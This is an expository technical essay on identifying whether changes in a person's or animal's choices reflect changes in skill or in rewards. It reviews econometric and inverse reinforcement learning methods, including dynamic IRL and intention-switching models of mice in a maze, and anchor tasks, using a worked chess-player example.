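Econometricians have debated the same question about differences between people. Survey respondents differ both in how erratically they choose and in what they want, and many researchers tried to estimate both differences at once. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argued that these efforts were misguided because the standard logit model "perfectly confounds scale with taste sensitivity".

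Hess and Rose start from the fact that a noisier person has smaller coefficients on everything. A model that lets all the coefficients vary and correlate with each other therefore already allows for differences in noise. If adding a separate noise term improves the fit, it does so by making the set of distributions more flexible. They warn that even when the estimated variation is all in the noise, part of it may be variation in taste that the assumed distributions could not represent. They allow that it should be possible to separate the two when other measurements besides the choices also depend on the noise.

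Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, illustrate the problem using the example of people buying efficient appliances, who may be offered a rebate or a loan on good terms. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to loans, which makes the coefficients for rebates and loans positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which makes the correlation negative. Differences in noise also create a positive correlation, because they enlarge or shrink both coefficients together. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all three effects, and the choices don't show how much each contributed. One popular model has a single parameter for correlation. Hess and Train argue that this parameter absorbs correlation from any source, though the model's users often interpret it as the amount of variation in noise.

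The same caution applies to comparing one person at two dates. If all of the chess player's coefficients have shrunk by half, she may have lost skill, but tiring of chess altogether would produce the same pattern. Concluding that her skill fell requires assuming that interest usually fades unevenly, affecting some coefficients more than others.

*Modelling Heterogeneity* (Tutz, 2019) shows that a change in skill can be separated from a change in reward if at least one coefficient stays the same. The paper compares two groups, but they could also be one person in January and in October. In its main example, from the sociologist Paul Allison, publishing articles appeared to improve men's chances of promotion to associate professor about twice as much as women's. Either departments rewarded men more for the same work, or women's promotions depended more on factors missing from the data, which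 would shrink all the women's coefficients. The ratio of the two noise levels is not identifiable if every coefficient may differ between the groups. But if at least one is the same in both, any apparent change in it must come from the noise, and the observer can use that change to correct the others.

Separating skill from reward then depends on finding a coefficient that stayed the same. Tutz suggests fitting an ordinary logit model and testing which coefficients don't differ between the groups, but for this purpose that test picks the wrong ones. If the player's skill has halved, a coefficient that looks unchanged has actually doubled. Treating it as constant makes the estimated change in skill almost zero, whatever really happened. The reason for believing that a reward stayed constant has to come from something other than these choices.

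### What behavior still reveals

If the softmax model is right and β is positive, relative rewards can still be recovered at every date, because β_t cancels out of their ratios. Suppose a commuter's choices give a coefficient of −0.10 for each minute of travel and −0.50 for each dollar. A minute is worth 20 cents to her, or $12 an hour. If a year later the coefficients are −0.05 and −0.25, an hour is still worth $12. She either chooses more carelessly or cares less about both time and money, and nobody can tell which from her choices. But if the later coefficients are −0.10 and −0.25, an hour is now worth $24. No change in β could have produced that, so her relative rewards have changed.

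An observer can therefore track relative rewards over time without knowing their strength, as long as β is positive. A negative β would reverse every preference. The method still depends on describing the choice correctly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If the commuter has only discovered that the slow road is often blocked, and the model lacks that information, the learned reward may look like a new taste for the toll road. In sequences of choices, the observer can recover the ratio of differences in Q, the full value of an action, but the immediate rewards behind those values can still depend on the assumed path of skill, as the sacrifice showed.

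Using one β for all of a person's choices is also a strong assumption about how people decline. An aging chess player may still see short tactics but miss long combinations, so that her β falls in some positions and not in others. Xing shows that if β may differ between pairs of options, the observer can recover the order of her preferences but not the ratios between the gaps in value. The observer can assume any values that put the more frequently chosen option of each pair ahead, then set β for that pair to the log-odds divided by the assumed gap. If she may also have *defaults*, which are pulls toward an option unrelated to its value, such as habit or the order in which she sees the moves, then any reward fits, because a default can make up whatever difference remains.

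Ignoring changes in skill can even reverse the inferred ranking of two moves. Xing gives an example that concerns attention but works equally well for dates. In it, moves A, B and C are always worth 2, 1 and 0 to the player. In January, when her β is 2, she chooses between B and C. In June, with β at 0.4, she chooses between A and B, and in October, with β at 0.2, between A and C. The log-odds in favor of the better move are 2, 0.4 and 0.4, so she is more likely to choose the better move each time. Yet a softmax model with a single β, fitted to equal numbers of choices from each month, ranks B above A. She chose B over C so often because her skill was high in January, but with a single β, those choices inflate B's estimated value.

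If her reward and β had both stayed the same, the log-odds of A over C would equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, which is 2.4. They are only 0.4, so something changed between January and October. The mismatch doesn't show whether her skill or her reward changed, because a change in either could produce it.

The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions as long as conditions stay the same. All four explanations of the October games imply that the player will choose the stronger move 73% of the time in November, if neither she nor her circumstances change further. Rawat and Rust cite two papers which show that some predictions about new conditions are identifiable even when the reward is not. But the explanations of the chess player's decline would lead to different predictions if, for example, someone offered her money for each good move. They also suggest different forecasts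 for next year, because lost interest may return more easily than skill lost to age.

### Impatience and changing tastes

The planner also includes how a person weighs the present against the future, and changes in behavior here can also be read in two ways. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one when they ordered a week ahead. When they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again a week later, only about 20% chose the healthy one. Many economists regard this as a standard demonstration of *time inconsistency*, as when a person joins a gym and then goes home instead of exercising.

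Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent plans could also choose a healthy snack in advance and later want to switch, if their tastes vary from day to day. Suppose that on four days out of five a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and on the fifth she feels overfull and prefers the healthy one by 5 units. When she orders in advance, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, and the healthy snack is better on average, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. So she orders it, and on four days out of five she wants to switch.

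Strack and Taubinsky prove that the example is typical. Roughly speaking, an observer can rule out a consistent planner only if the person chooses an option in advance even though she is certain to prefer a particular alternative when the time comes. This holds even if the observer knows how she ranks all the options on every kind of day. Ruling out inconsistency is harder still. Strack and Taubinsky also count misjudging one's own future tastes as a failure of consistency, so an observer cannot detect that bias from the same choices either.

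Time inconsistency may still be common, and Strack and Taubinsky say they do not question its existence. But they find that in recent data, stable differences between people explain only a small part of who revises a choice and when, which suggests that changing tastes or new information play a large role. This is evidence about how often tastes fluctuate, and it cannot be used to tell which revisions were lapses.

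The exception is when people state at both dates how much they would pay for one option over the other. The observer can then measure inconsistency, provided that money is worth the same to these people on every kind of day. Money is then a reward that is known not to change, like the constant coefficient in the comparison of two groups. If the value of money also fluctuates, the observer can conclude only that the true degree of impatience lies somewhere between the lowest and highest estimates in the data, a range that often includes no impatience at all.

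### What a wrong attribution costs

An assistant that sees only the chess player's games has to decide whether to arrange lessons, choose her moves for her or leave her alone. Comparing January with October requires a unit whose value to her has not changed, so we assume that an hour of her free time is worth the same in both months and measure everything in those hours. We also assume that lessons would restore her β to 1 if it has fallen below 1, and would otherwise have no effect.

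At log-odds of 1.0 she picks the weaker move 27% of the time. If her skill has halved and the gap is still 2, she loses an average of 0.27 × 2, or about 0.54, per decision. After lessons she would pick the weaker move 12% of the time and lose 0.24 per decision, so lessons would reduce her average loss by 0.30. The first two columns of figures below come from repeating this calculation for the other explanations and rounding at the end.

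| Explanation | Gain from lessons | Gain from taking over, if weaker moves are mistakes | Gain from taking over, if she has reasons for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill halves | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.63 |
| Reward strength halves | 0 | 0.27 | −0.31 |
| Skill doubles, strength falls to a quarter | 0 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Skill falls to a quarter, strength doubles | 1.00 | 1.08 | −1.25 |

Suppose now that the lessons take up free time worth 0.2 per decision to her, and that choosing her own moves is worth 0.4 to her. If her skill has halved, taking over is best, with a net gain of 0.14 against 0.10 for lessons. If her skill has fallen to a quarter while her interest doubled, lessons are best, with a net gain of 0.80 against 0.68 for taking over. In the two remaining cases, the assistant should leave her alone. The games are identical in all four cases, so the assistant cannot tell from them which of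 the three decisions is right.

The last column uses the economists' reading of the softmax model, in which none of her moves is a mistake. Always playing the stronger move for her then leaves her worse off whenever she had a reason to choose the weaker one. The average loss is (1/β)·log(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.31/β. Under this reading, taking over harms her in every case, and it harms her most in the case where it would help most if her weaker moves were mistakes.

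Overestimating and underestimating a person's ability have different consequences. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) considers robots that learn from human demonstrations and misjudge what the human can do. A robot that overestimates the person treats a limitation as a choice. If someone spills coffee because she can't hold the cup steady, the robot may conclude that she wanted to spill it, and in the worst case it becomes completely certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates the person learns too little. If it believes that she could not have acted otherwise, it learns nothing from her actions and keeps the beliefs it started with. An assistant that assumes the October player has her January skill risks overestimating her, because it would interpret every combination she misses as one she didn't want.

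Simulation results are consistent with this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports poor estimates of the reward when the assumed β was far above the true one. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming softmax errors badly damages the estimate when people err in another way, such as looking only a short distance ahead. Knowing the right type of error often helped considerably, even when its size was wrong. For the chess player, whether she has stopped looking ahead may therefore matter more than exactly how much her play has worsened. But the researchers knew the true planner of the people they simulated, while an observer of her games doesn't know hers.

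Even an assistant asked only to protect her abilities, and not to take a view on what she wants, would have to assume something about her reward. It would need to monitor β, which is the log-odds divided by the value gap, and the value gap is part of her reward. From the same October games, it would calculate a β of 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on how much it assumed she cared. It would warn of a decline in skill at 0.25 or 0.5, find nothing unusual at 1, and report a large improvement at 2.

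If the assistant tracked her success rate instead, it would count any loss of interest as damage. It could then meet its target either by teaching her to play or by making her care more about winning. If it assumed for simplicity that her interest never changes, it would mistake a player who had happily moved on to other things for one whose skill was declining, and it would keep sending her back to lessons.

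## Assuming that change is slow, rare or of different speeds

If skill and reward strength can take any value on any date, every history of skill fits the recorded behavior. But people and animals rarely change arbitrarily. A chess player doesn't lose her skill at tactics on Tuesday and regain it on Wednesday, and a thirsty animal stays thirsty until it drinks. Several methods therefore make assumptions about how quickly or how often someone changes. Most apply these assumptions only to the reward and hold skill fixed.

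### Letting only the reward change

Much of this work uses one set of recordings of mice. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, two groups of ten mice wandered for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 locations. The mice in one group were thirsty and could drink at a port at the end of one branch. The others had free access to water beforehand and found no port in the maze.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, developed *dynamic IRL* to infer what these mice wanted from moment to moment. They describe the reward as a mixture of a few *goal maps*. Each map g_k assigns a fixed number to every location, and only the weights w change over time:

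r_t(s) = w_{1,t}·g_1(s) + … + w_{K,t}·g_K(s)

This reduces the number of unknowns. In a run of 20 one-second steps, a separate reward for every location at every step would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers, while two goal maps and their weights require 2 × (127 + 20) = 294.

Ashwood and colleagues also assume that each weight follows a *random walk*, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Small steps are more likely than large ones, so the method favors histories in which the weights change gradually. Their reason is that thirst, hunger and fatigue change little from one decision to the next. They fit the model by alternately improving the maps with the weights fixed and the weights with the maps fixed. They choose the number of maps and the typical step size by checking which settings best predict runs left out of the fitting.

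The first test of dynamic IRL used simulated trips through a five-by-five grid. The reward for reaching water started high and fell over 50 steps, while the reward for going home rose. Using 160 of the 200 trips, dynamic IRL closely recovered both maps and both sets of weights, apart from the constants and units that cannot be inferred from behavior. But the simulated agent's β never changed, so this test could not show what the method does when skill drifts.

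For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. Water was the most rewarding location at the start of a run, but home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave many locations a positive reward and the home port a negative one. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted the held-out runs much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

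The justification for the random walk was that motives change slowly, but the estimated goals of the thirsty mice changed places within about six decisions. This may be because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had little reason to stay. A fixed reward that depended on whether the mouse had just drunk could therefore produce the same return home.

Dynamic IRL has no separate parameter for skill. Ashwood and colleagues say it doesn't need one, because larger weights already make the predicted choices more consistent. In effect, β is fixed at 1, and any change in skill appears as a change in the weights. If a mouse grew tired and took more wrong turns while wanting water as much as ever, the method would infer smaller weights, and so weaker rewards. Ashwood and colleagues list fatigue among the reasons an animal's goals might change, but fatigue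 could equally make the animal less accurate. The switch from water to home is a safer finding, because a lower β would make a mouse wander more but would not ordinarily send it home. Their selection of similar runs also excluded roughly the first 25 runs of each mouse. They welcomed this because they were not studying learning, but skill was probably changing fastest in those runs.

Researchers make the same assumption about people. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) models people's movements as they reach for a target, treating each one as a compromise among seven kinds of cost. Letting the weights on these costs vary during the movement reduced the error in reconstructing it by 27% on average. Only the weights could vary, so if people controlled their arms less precisely at some stage of the movement,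 the weights would have had to account for that too.

One could just as reasonably assume that the reward is fixed and skill changes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) points out that people who demonstrate a task to a robot may get faster as they come to understand it, and that people who label images may misread the instructions at first. Their policies change while their goals stay the same. A method that holds skill fixed would wrongly attribute the change in policy to a change in goals.

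### Sudden switches or gradual change

Dynamic IRL assumes that goals fade in and out, while other models assume that an animal has one goal at a time and switches abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models an animal as having a small set of reward functions, called intentions. At every step, the animal either keeps its current intention or switches to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. The fitting procedure starts from a guess and estimates the probability that each step belonged to each intention. It then re-estimates each intention's reward function from the steps that probably belonged to that intention, updates the switching probabilities, and repeats.

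On the same maze runs, this model predicted held-out behavior better than dynamic IRL, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The thirsty mice started with a "thirsty" intention, later switched to a "tired" one, and seldom switched back. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve.

But the two methods differ in more than whether they treat change as sudden or gradual. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues found that their method beat dynamic IRL even when both had only one intention and so could not represent any change. They attribute this to a more accurate way of computing rewards, which may also explain part of the advantage in the maze. Dynamic IRL also uses the same weights for every run, so it assumes that all mice have the same reward six seconds after they set out. If mice switch suddenly but at different moments,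 the average over many runs will look gradual. The switching model can place the switch at a different moment in each run, which may explain some of its advantage.

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that had to work out which of two spouts gave water. The correct spout changed whenever a mouse was doing well. Under the best-performing intention, "exploitation", the mice chose correctly 86% of the time. Under another, "disengaged", they chose correctly 64% of the time, because they tended to return to a spout that had just given water but chose almost at random after an error. The model represents disengagement as a different reward function. A mouse that wanted water as much as before, but often failed to learn from an error, would have made the same choices.

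Later models relax the rule that switching depends only on the current intention. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let switching also depend on where the animal is, and let the reward depend on where it has just been. They could then analyze 238 stretches of 500 steps each, instead of selected runs of about 20 steps. They found water, home and explore modes. In the explore mode, a mouse at the water port had a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense given the 90-second wait.

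Ke and colleagues explicitly assume that the mice acted optimally for their internal rewards, because within the first hour the mice were already taking the best route from the entrance to the water. This is good evidence that the mice knew the maze, but it doesn't show that they were equally accurate for the next six hours.

The same assumption affects how Ke and colleagues interpret mice that wandered in an empty arena. Over time, the mice spent more of the session in two modes that strongly rewarded pausing. They would have slowed down whether they wanted to rest or could no longer keep up their activity. Recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, partly check the inferred rewards against evidence other than behavior. The correlation between the two reached 0.40 and 0.48 in two of the five modes, but neither was one of the pausing modes that became more common.

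Motives such as frustration may also build up over many steps. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to summarize everything the animal has done so far and estimates its current intention from that summary. On the 238 maze recordings, the average log-likelihood of held-out actions was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues (higher is better). The fit kept improving up to six intentions, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried. They chose three for the maze because it has only two obvious events (drinking and returning home), the gains leveled off from four intentions onward, and Ke and colleagues had also used three. They also penalized rapid switching. The number of goals and how long each one lasts therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices.

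Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, take the opposite view, arguing that dividing behavior into separate states creates artificial boundaries. An animal grooming its side may also be turning, so they describe behavior as a mixture of components whose weights can vary smoothly. Yet for the maze they too assume that the mouse switches among distinct strategies. Each view may be right about a different kind of behavior, with body movements blending into one another and destinations changing abruptly.

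*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the switching approach to people in repeated public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. A player who starts paying less may have become less generous, or may have just realized that keeping the money pays better. Either change can be sudden, so knowing that the player's behavior changed suddenly would not show which one occurred.

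### The fewest changes that fit

An observer can look for the explanation with the fewest changes in reward instead of specifying how rewards change. Shehab and colleagues start from all the time-varying rewards that reproduce an observed policy when β is fixed, and give an algorithm that finds one with as few switches as possible.

The algorithm works backward from the last step. It extends an interval toward the beginning for as long as a single constant reward can explain every policy in it, then starts a new interval. Suppose the last interval reaches back only to step 30. Any other explanation must also have a switch at step 30 or later, since otherwise a single reward could explain every policy from step 29 onward. Repeating this argument for each earlier interval shows that no explanation has fewer switches.

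The argument requires that whether a constant reward fits an interval doesn't depend on how the observer explained the later steps. Reward shaping guarantees this. If a different explanation of the later steps changes the value of each state s by d(s), adding d(s) − γ·E[d(s')] to the reward throughout the interval leaves the policy as it was. (The published proof adjusts only the interval's last reward, which would itself create a switch, but the shaping argument repairs it.)

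This settles the smallest number of switches but not when they happened, because the algorithm puts each switch at the earliest possible date and other explanations with the same number may put it later. The reward within each interval is still known only up to shaping. Most importantly for the chess player, the algorithm attributes every switch to the reward because β is fixed. If her skill suddenly halved and her goals stayed the same, it would output one change of goals. If β could switch too, one change in skill would explain the record as well as one change in reward strength.

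Finding the switches also takes a lot of data. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent in a five-by-five grid for 50 steps, with five switches at random times, and repeated this for ten reward functions. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches every time. It also found all five with 8 million recorded trips, but only 3.5 on average with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. Even 200,000 trips provide an average of 8,000 choices for each location at each step, far more than anyone will record of one person. The algorithm misses switches because it accepts any reward that fits within the margin of error, and with less data that margin is wide enough to fit a history with fewer switches. It never found too many switches in these tests, so when it finds few, the person may have changed more often than it detected.

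How slow a change must be also depends on how fast the observer can learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* analyzes an observer who continually updates an estimate of a reward that jumps at random. This observer sees not only actions but also noisy measurements of how the reward would change if the agent behaved slightly differently. If jumps are rare relative to the updates, the observer can treat the reward as almost constant. If the two speeds are similar, the estimate follows the jumps. If jumps are much more frequent, the observer recovers only an average of the different rewards, weighted by how often each applies. Similarly, someone who needs a month of games to estimate a chess player's goals would not notice that she plays to win on some evenings and for fun on others.

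### When the split between skill and reward is unique

Now let both skill and reward strength change. Relative rewards are recoverable at each date, so what remains is how to divide the overall strength of behavior. For the chess player's two moves, the log-odds equal her skill times the value gap. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

m_t = b_t + s_t

Here m_t is the logarithm of the log-odds, which the observer knows, b_t is log skill, and s_t is log reward strength (not a state). The log-odds must be positive for m_t to be defined, as they are for a player who favors the stronger move. Her log-odds fell from 2.0 in January to 1.0 in October, so m_t fell by ln 2, or 0.69. The observer wants to know how much of that fall came from a change in skill.

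An assumption about change limits b to one set of allowed paths and s to another. Suppose any allowed path for b can occur with any allowed path for s. Call the difference between two allowed paths for b a b-difference, and define an s-difference in the same way. Then the split is unique up to a constant for every record exactly when every path that is both a b-difference and an s-difference is constant.

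To prove this, suppose two allowed splits, (b, s) and (b′, s′), produce the same record. Then b + s = b′ + s′, so b − b′ = s′ − s. The left side is a b-difference and the right side is an s-difference. If only constants can be both, the two splits differ by a constant, which only changes the unit of reward. Conversely, suppose some non-constant path d is both a b-difference and an s-difference. Then there are allowed paths with d = b − b′ = s′ − s, so b + s = b′ + s′, and the two splits produce the same record but disagree about how skill changed.

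Dynamic IRL passes this test because it assumes that skill does not change, so every b-difference is constant. A model that lets both skill and reward strength follow any smooth path fails the test, because a slow decline could come from either one.

A limit on the speed of change still narrows the possibilities. Suppose neither b nor s can change by more than 0.1 a month, or about 10%. Over the nine months from January to October, each can change by at most 0.9. Since the two changes must add up to −0.69, the change in b lies between −0.9 and 0.21. Her skill may have changed by anything from a 59% fall to a 23% rise. This rules out the explanations in which her skill doubled or fell to a quarter, but not those in which only her skill or only her interest changed.

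Changes in two quantities can be separated in only one way if one quantity changes only in sudden steps, the other changes continuously, and the observer watches without interruption. Any two ways of splitting the same record could differ only by a constant, because the difference would have to be both a step path and a continuous one. If a player lost interest overnight while her skill slowly declined with age, the jump would measure her loss of interest and the remaining change would measure her decline in skill. With monthly records, the size of the jump is uncertain by as much as her skill can change in a month. The observer must also know in advance which quantity jumps, because a stroke that suddenly reduced her skill, combined with a slow loss of interest, could leave the same record.

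### If both follow random walks

An observer may prefer to treat some paths as more likely than others instead of forbidding any. Suppose b and s both follow random walks, as the weights in dynamic IRL do, and that their steps are independent, with variances q_b and q_s. The observer sees only the sum of the two steps each month. For bell-shaped steps, the best estimate of the change in log skill is a fixed share of the observed change:

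estimated change in b = q_b/(q_b + q_s) × change in m

The remaining uncertainty about that month's change in b has variance q_b·q_s/(q_b + q_s). Later months don't reduce it, because their steps are independent of this one. The monthly variances add up, so after T months the total variance is T times as large.

The total variance q_b + q_s can be determined from a long record, since it is the variance of the monthly changes in m. But any given record is equally probable under every pair with the same total, so no amount of data favors one split between q_b and q_s over another. The table applies three such pairs, each with a total of 0.02, to the chess player's fall of 0.69.

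| Assumed variance of monthly steps (skill, reward strength) | Fall in log skill | Estimated skill in October (January = 1) | Standard deviation of log skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016, 0.004 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.010, 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.004, 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

The estimates in each row come from the assumed shares, even though the standard deviations make the row look informative. Uncertainty also keeps growing. With equal variances, the standard deviation rises from 0.21 after nine months to 0.49 after four years. Dynamic IRL corresponds to setting q_b to zero, which attributes the entire fall to the reward and leaves no uncertainty about skill.

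### If skill is fast and goals are slow

The data can separate two processes that change at different speeds. Suppose the player's skill varies from day to day around a stable average, as it might with sleep or fatigue, and one day's deviation doesn't affect the next day's. Let b have variance 0.09, and let her reward strength follow a random walk whose daily steps have variance 0.01.

A rebound then tends to follow a bad day, whereas a change in reward strength persists. The covariance between one day's change in m and the next day's is therefore minus the variance of b, or −0.09. The variance of the daily changes is 2 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19. With a long enough record, the observer can estimate both numbers and solve for the two variances, so the data determine what the observer had to assume when both quantities were random walks.

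To follow reward strength, the observer can use a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for updating an estimate as new measurements arrive. Each day the observer predicts that reward strength is unchanged and then moves the estimate part of the way toward the new value of m, after subtracting the average of b. Let P be the variance of the error after an update. Before the next update it grows to P + 0.01, and combining that prediction with a new measurement whose noise has variance 0.09 reduces it again. The error settles where the two effects balance:

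P = (P + 0.01) × 0.09 / (P + 0.01 + 0.09)

This simplifies to P² + 0.01·P − 0.0009 = 0, which gives P = 0.0254 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. Each update moves the estimate 28% of the way toward the new value. Since b and s add up to m, the error in log skill is equally large, which corresponds to an error of about 17% in skill. This error doesn't grow however long the observer watches. Re-estimating earlier days using data from later ones reduces the standard deviation to about 0.12.

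These errors are measured from an unknown starting constant, because a higher average level of skill can still be offset by a lower level of reward strength. The split for any given day also never becomes exact, because a random walk can look like daily fluctuation for a while. The paths therefore overlap, and the uniqueness condition fails. The difference in speed only makes some splits much more probable than others.

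Changes in skill are harder to separate from changes in goals if good and bad days carry over. Suppose 90% of each day's deviation in skill persists to the next day, with the overall variance still 0.09. The correlation between one day's change in m and the next then shrinks from −0.47 to −0.03, which is much harder to distinguish from zero. With complete carry-over, skill becomes a random walk, and the data again cannot be used to estimate the shares.

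The observer also has to estimate m from a limited number of choices. If the player makes 50 decisions a day at log-odds of about 1.0, sampling error adds a variance of about 0.10 to m, slightly more than the real fluctuation in her skill adds. This error is also independent from day to day, so an observer who ignores it will mistake it for unsteady skill. The observer can calculate the size of the error from the number of decisions and allow for it, but the standard deviation of the estimated reward strength then rises from 0.16 to about 0.20.

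The observer in this example can identify a fast component and a slow one from the data, but calling the fast one skill and the slow one goals is a further assumption. The mice in the maze appeared to change goals within seconds, and the snack choices that Strack and Taubinsky discuss suggest that people's tastes can vary from day to day. A chess player's skill may decline over decades. If her interest in winning varied with her mood while her skill drifted slowly, the equations would be the same with the names exchanged. Skill and goals could also each have a fast part and a slow part. In all these cases the observer could estimate the same variances, 0.09 and 0.01, from the same games.

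## Structure shared across tasks and environments

The chess player's other activities might show which changes in her results came from skill, even though the timing of those changes cannot. If she uses the same abilities in chess and bridge, a decline in those abilities would lower her results in both, while a loss of interest in chess would lower only her chess results. Several methods rely on this kind of comparison, and each must assume that something stays the same between tasks or between dates.

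### Why more tasks are not enough

Suppose a person has the same skill in K tasks, while the reward strength in each task can change independently. Taking logarithms as before, the record of task k at date t is

m_{k,t} = b_t + s_{k,t}

Here b_t is log skill and s_{k,t} is log reward strength in task k. The observer knows K paths over time, one for each task, and wants to find K + 1 paths: the K reward strengths and skill. Each further task adds one known path and one unknown path, so there is always one more unknown path than known paths. Adding any path to b_t and subtracting it from every s_{k,t} leaves all the records unchanged.

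The extra tasks still provide some information, because subtracting one task's record from another's cancels skill and leaves the difference in log reward strength. If the player's log-odds halve in chess but stay the same in bridge, the importance of chess relative to bridge has halved, whatever happened to her skill. Only one path is missing, so learning how reward strength changed in a single task would determine everything else.

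### Adding an anchor task

An *anchor task* is one whose reward the observer knows or assumes to be constant. Suppose the chess player also checks problems for a newspaper, picking between two candidate solutions for a fixed fee per correct answer. We assume that the fee matters as much to her in October as in January, so any change in her log-odds of answering correctly reflects a change in skill.

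In January she chooses correctly 88% of the time, both on the problems and in her own games. By October, her accuracy in her own games has fallen to 73%. We set her January skill to 1. The explanation for the fall then depends on her October accuracy on the problems.

| October accuracy on the problems | October skill | October value gap in her own games (January = 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
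| 82% | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 88% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If her accuracy on the problems also fell to 73%, her skill halved, and that explains the whole decline in her games. If it stayed at 88%, her goals in chess changed. If it fell only to 82%, both her skill and her goals changed.

The estimate also depends on how many problems she checks. If she checks 200 each month, a fall from 88% to 73% gives an estimated skill of 0.50, with a 95% range from about 0.34 to 0.73.

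Any error about the anchor affects the conclusions about every other task. Suppose the player finds a better-paid job, so the newspaper's fee is worth a fifth less to her. Her skill hasn't changed, but the observer will report that it has fallen by a fifth. If the value gap in her own games has really fallen to 1.0, the observer will calculate it as 1.25.

An anchor task differs from what Rawat and Rust call an "anchor action", the action whose reward economists assume they know in every state. Setting that reward to zero removes the ambiguity left by reward shaping, but it doesn't separate skill from reward strength, because zero stays zero however economists rescale the other rewards.

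### When skill differs between tasks

The anchor calculation assumes that the player's skill at problems and her skill in games change together. If each task has its own skill path, K tasks have 2K unknown paths, and the anchor determines only the skill at the anchor task. Suppose she still spots short combinations but can no longer concentrate for four hours. Her accuracy stays at 88% on the problems but falls to 73% in games, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she cares less about chess.

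If the two skills can differ, but only within a limit, the conclusion is less precise but may still hold. Suppose her skill in games is between 0.8 and 1.25 times her skill at problems. If the problems show no change, the October value gap in her games lies between 0.8 and 1.25. It was 2.0 in January, so her interest has fallen by at least 37%.

In a small experiment in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the same people pursuing the same goals had to be modeled with different values of β for two tasks. Seven people received five reward functions for moving through a grid. For each one, they demonstrated five routes, which slippery controls made difficult, and made five comparisons between routes. The researchers estimated β from the data for four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. For the demonstrations, this gave better results than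 assuming β = 1. It mattered less for the comparisons, where people were already close to optimal.

Simulations in the same paper show that a β estimated with one reward may not hold for another, even in the same task. The estimated β was nearly the same for every reward when the simulated people were shortsighted, but it varied more when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In the second case, an observer who measured β with one reward could misjudge the person's skill with another, even if the person made the same kind of error with both.

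Overestimating β damages the inferred reward more than underestimating it does, so the paper recommends guessing low when β is uncertain. This advice suits an observer who wants to know the person's goals, but an observer who followed it while monitoring her skill would risk reporting a decline that never happened.

The experiment also depended on people adopting the goals that the researchers gave them, which they acknowledge may be hard to achieve. A participant who found the assigned goal boring might perform badly for that reason, and her boredom would then affect the estimate of β.

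### Assuming that few goals change at once

The observer may not have a task that is certain to be a good anchor. The observer can instead make the weaker assumption that fewer than half of the person's goals changed between two dates, without specifying which ones. The change in log skill is then the change in m that more than half of the tasks share.

Only one value can satisfy this condition. Suppose two values for the change in skill each left reward strength constant in more than half of the tasks. Any two majorities of the same set of tasks share at least one task. In that task, both values would have to equal the observed change in m, so they would be the same.

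Suppose the player takes part in five games and uses the same skill in all of them.

| Game | Log-odds in January | Log-odds in October | October as a share of January | Inferred change in interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Down by a third |
| Bridge | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 | None |
| Scrabble | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | None |
| Backgammon | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.75 | None |
| Checkers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | Up by a third |

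Three of the five games show a fall of a quarter, so the observer concludes that her skill fell by a quarter. The log-odds in chess fell further because she also lost interest in it, while greater interest in checkers made up for the loss of skill. Real measurements would not match exactly, but the median change would be a reasonable estimate of the change in skill. Like the small number of goal maps in dynamic IRL, this assumption works by limiting how many things can change.

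It fails if the person loses motivation in general. Suppose the player becomes depressed and all five games matter a quarter less to her, but her skill is unchanged. The table would contain the same log-odds, and the observer would report a loss of skill.

We can write this case as s_{k,t} = g_t + u_{k,t}, where g_t is general motivation and u_{k,t} is her particular interest in task k. Even if the observer knows that most of the particular interests are constant, he can infer only changes in b_t + g_t from the records. More games make the estimate of that sum more precise but don't help separate b_t from g_t. The assumption excludes a general loss of motivation by counting it as five changes of goal, although it may have a single cause. An observer who believed that moods change more easily than abilities could attribute the same shared decline to motivation.

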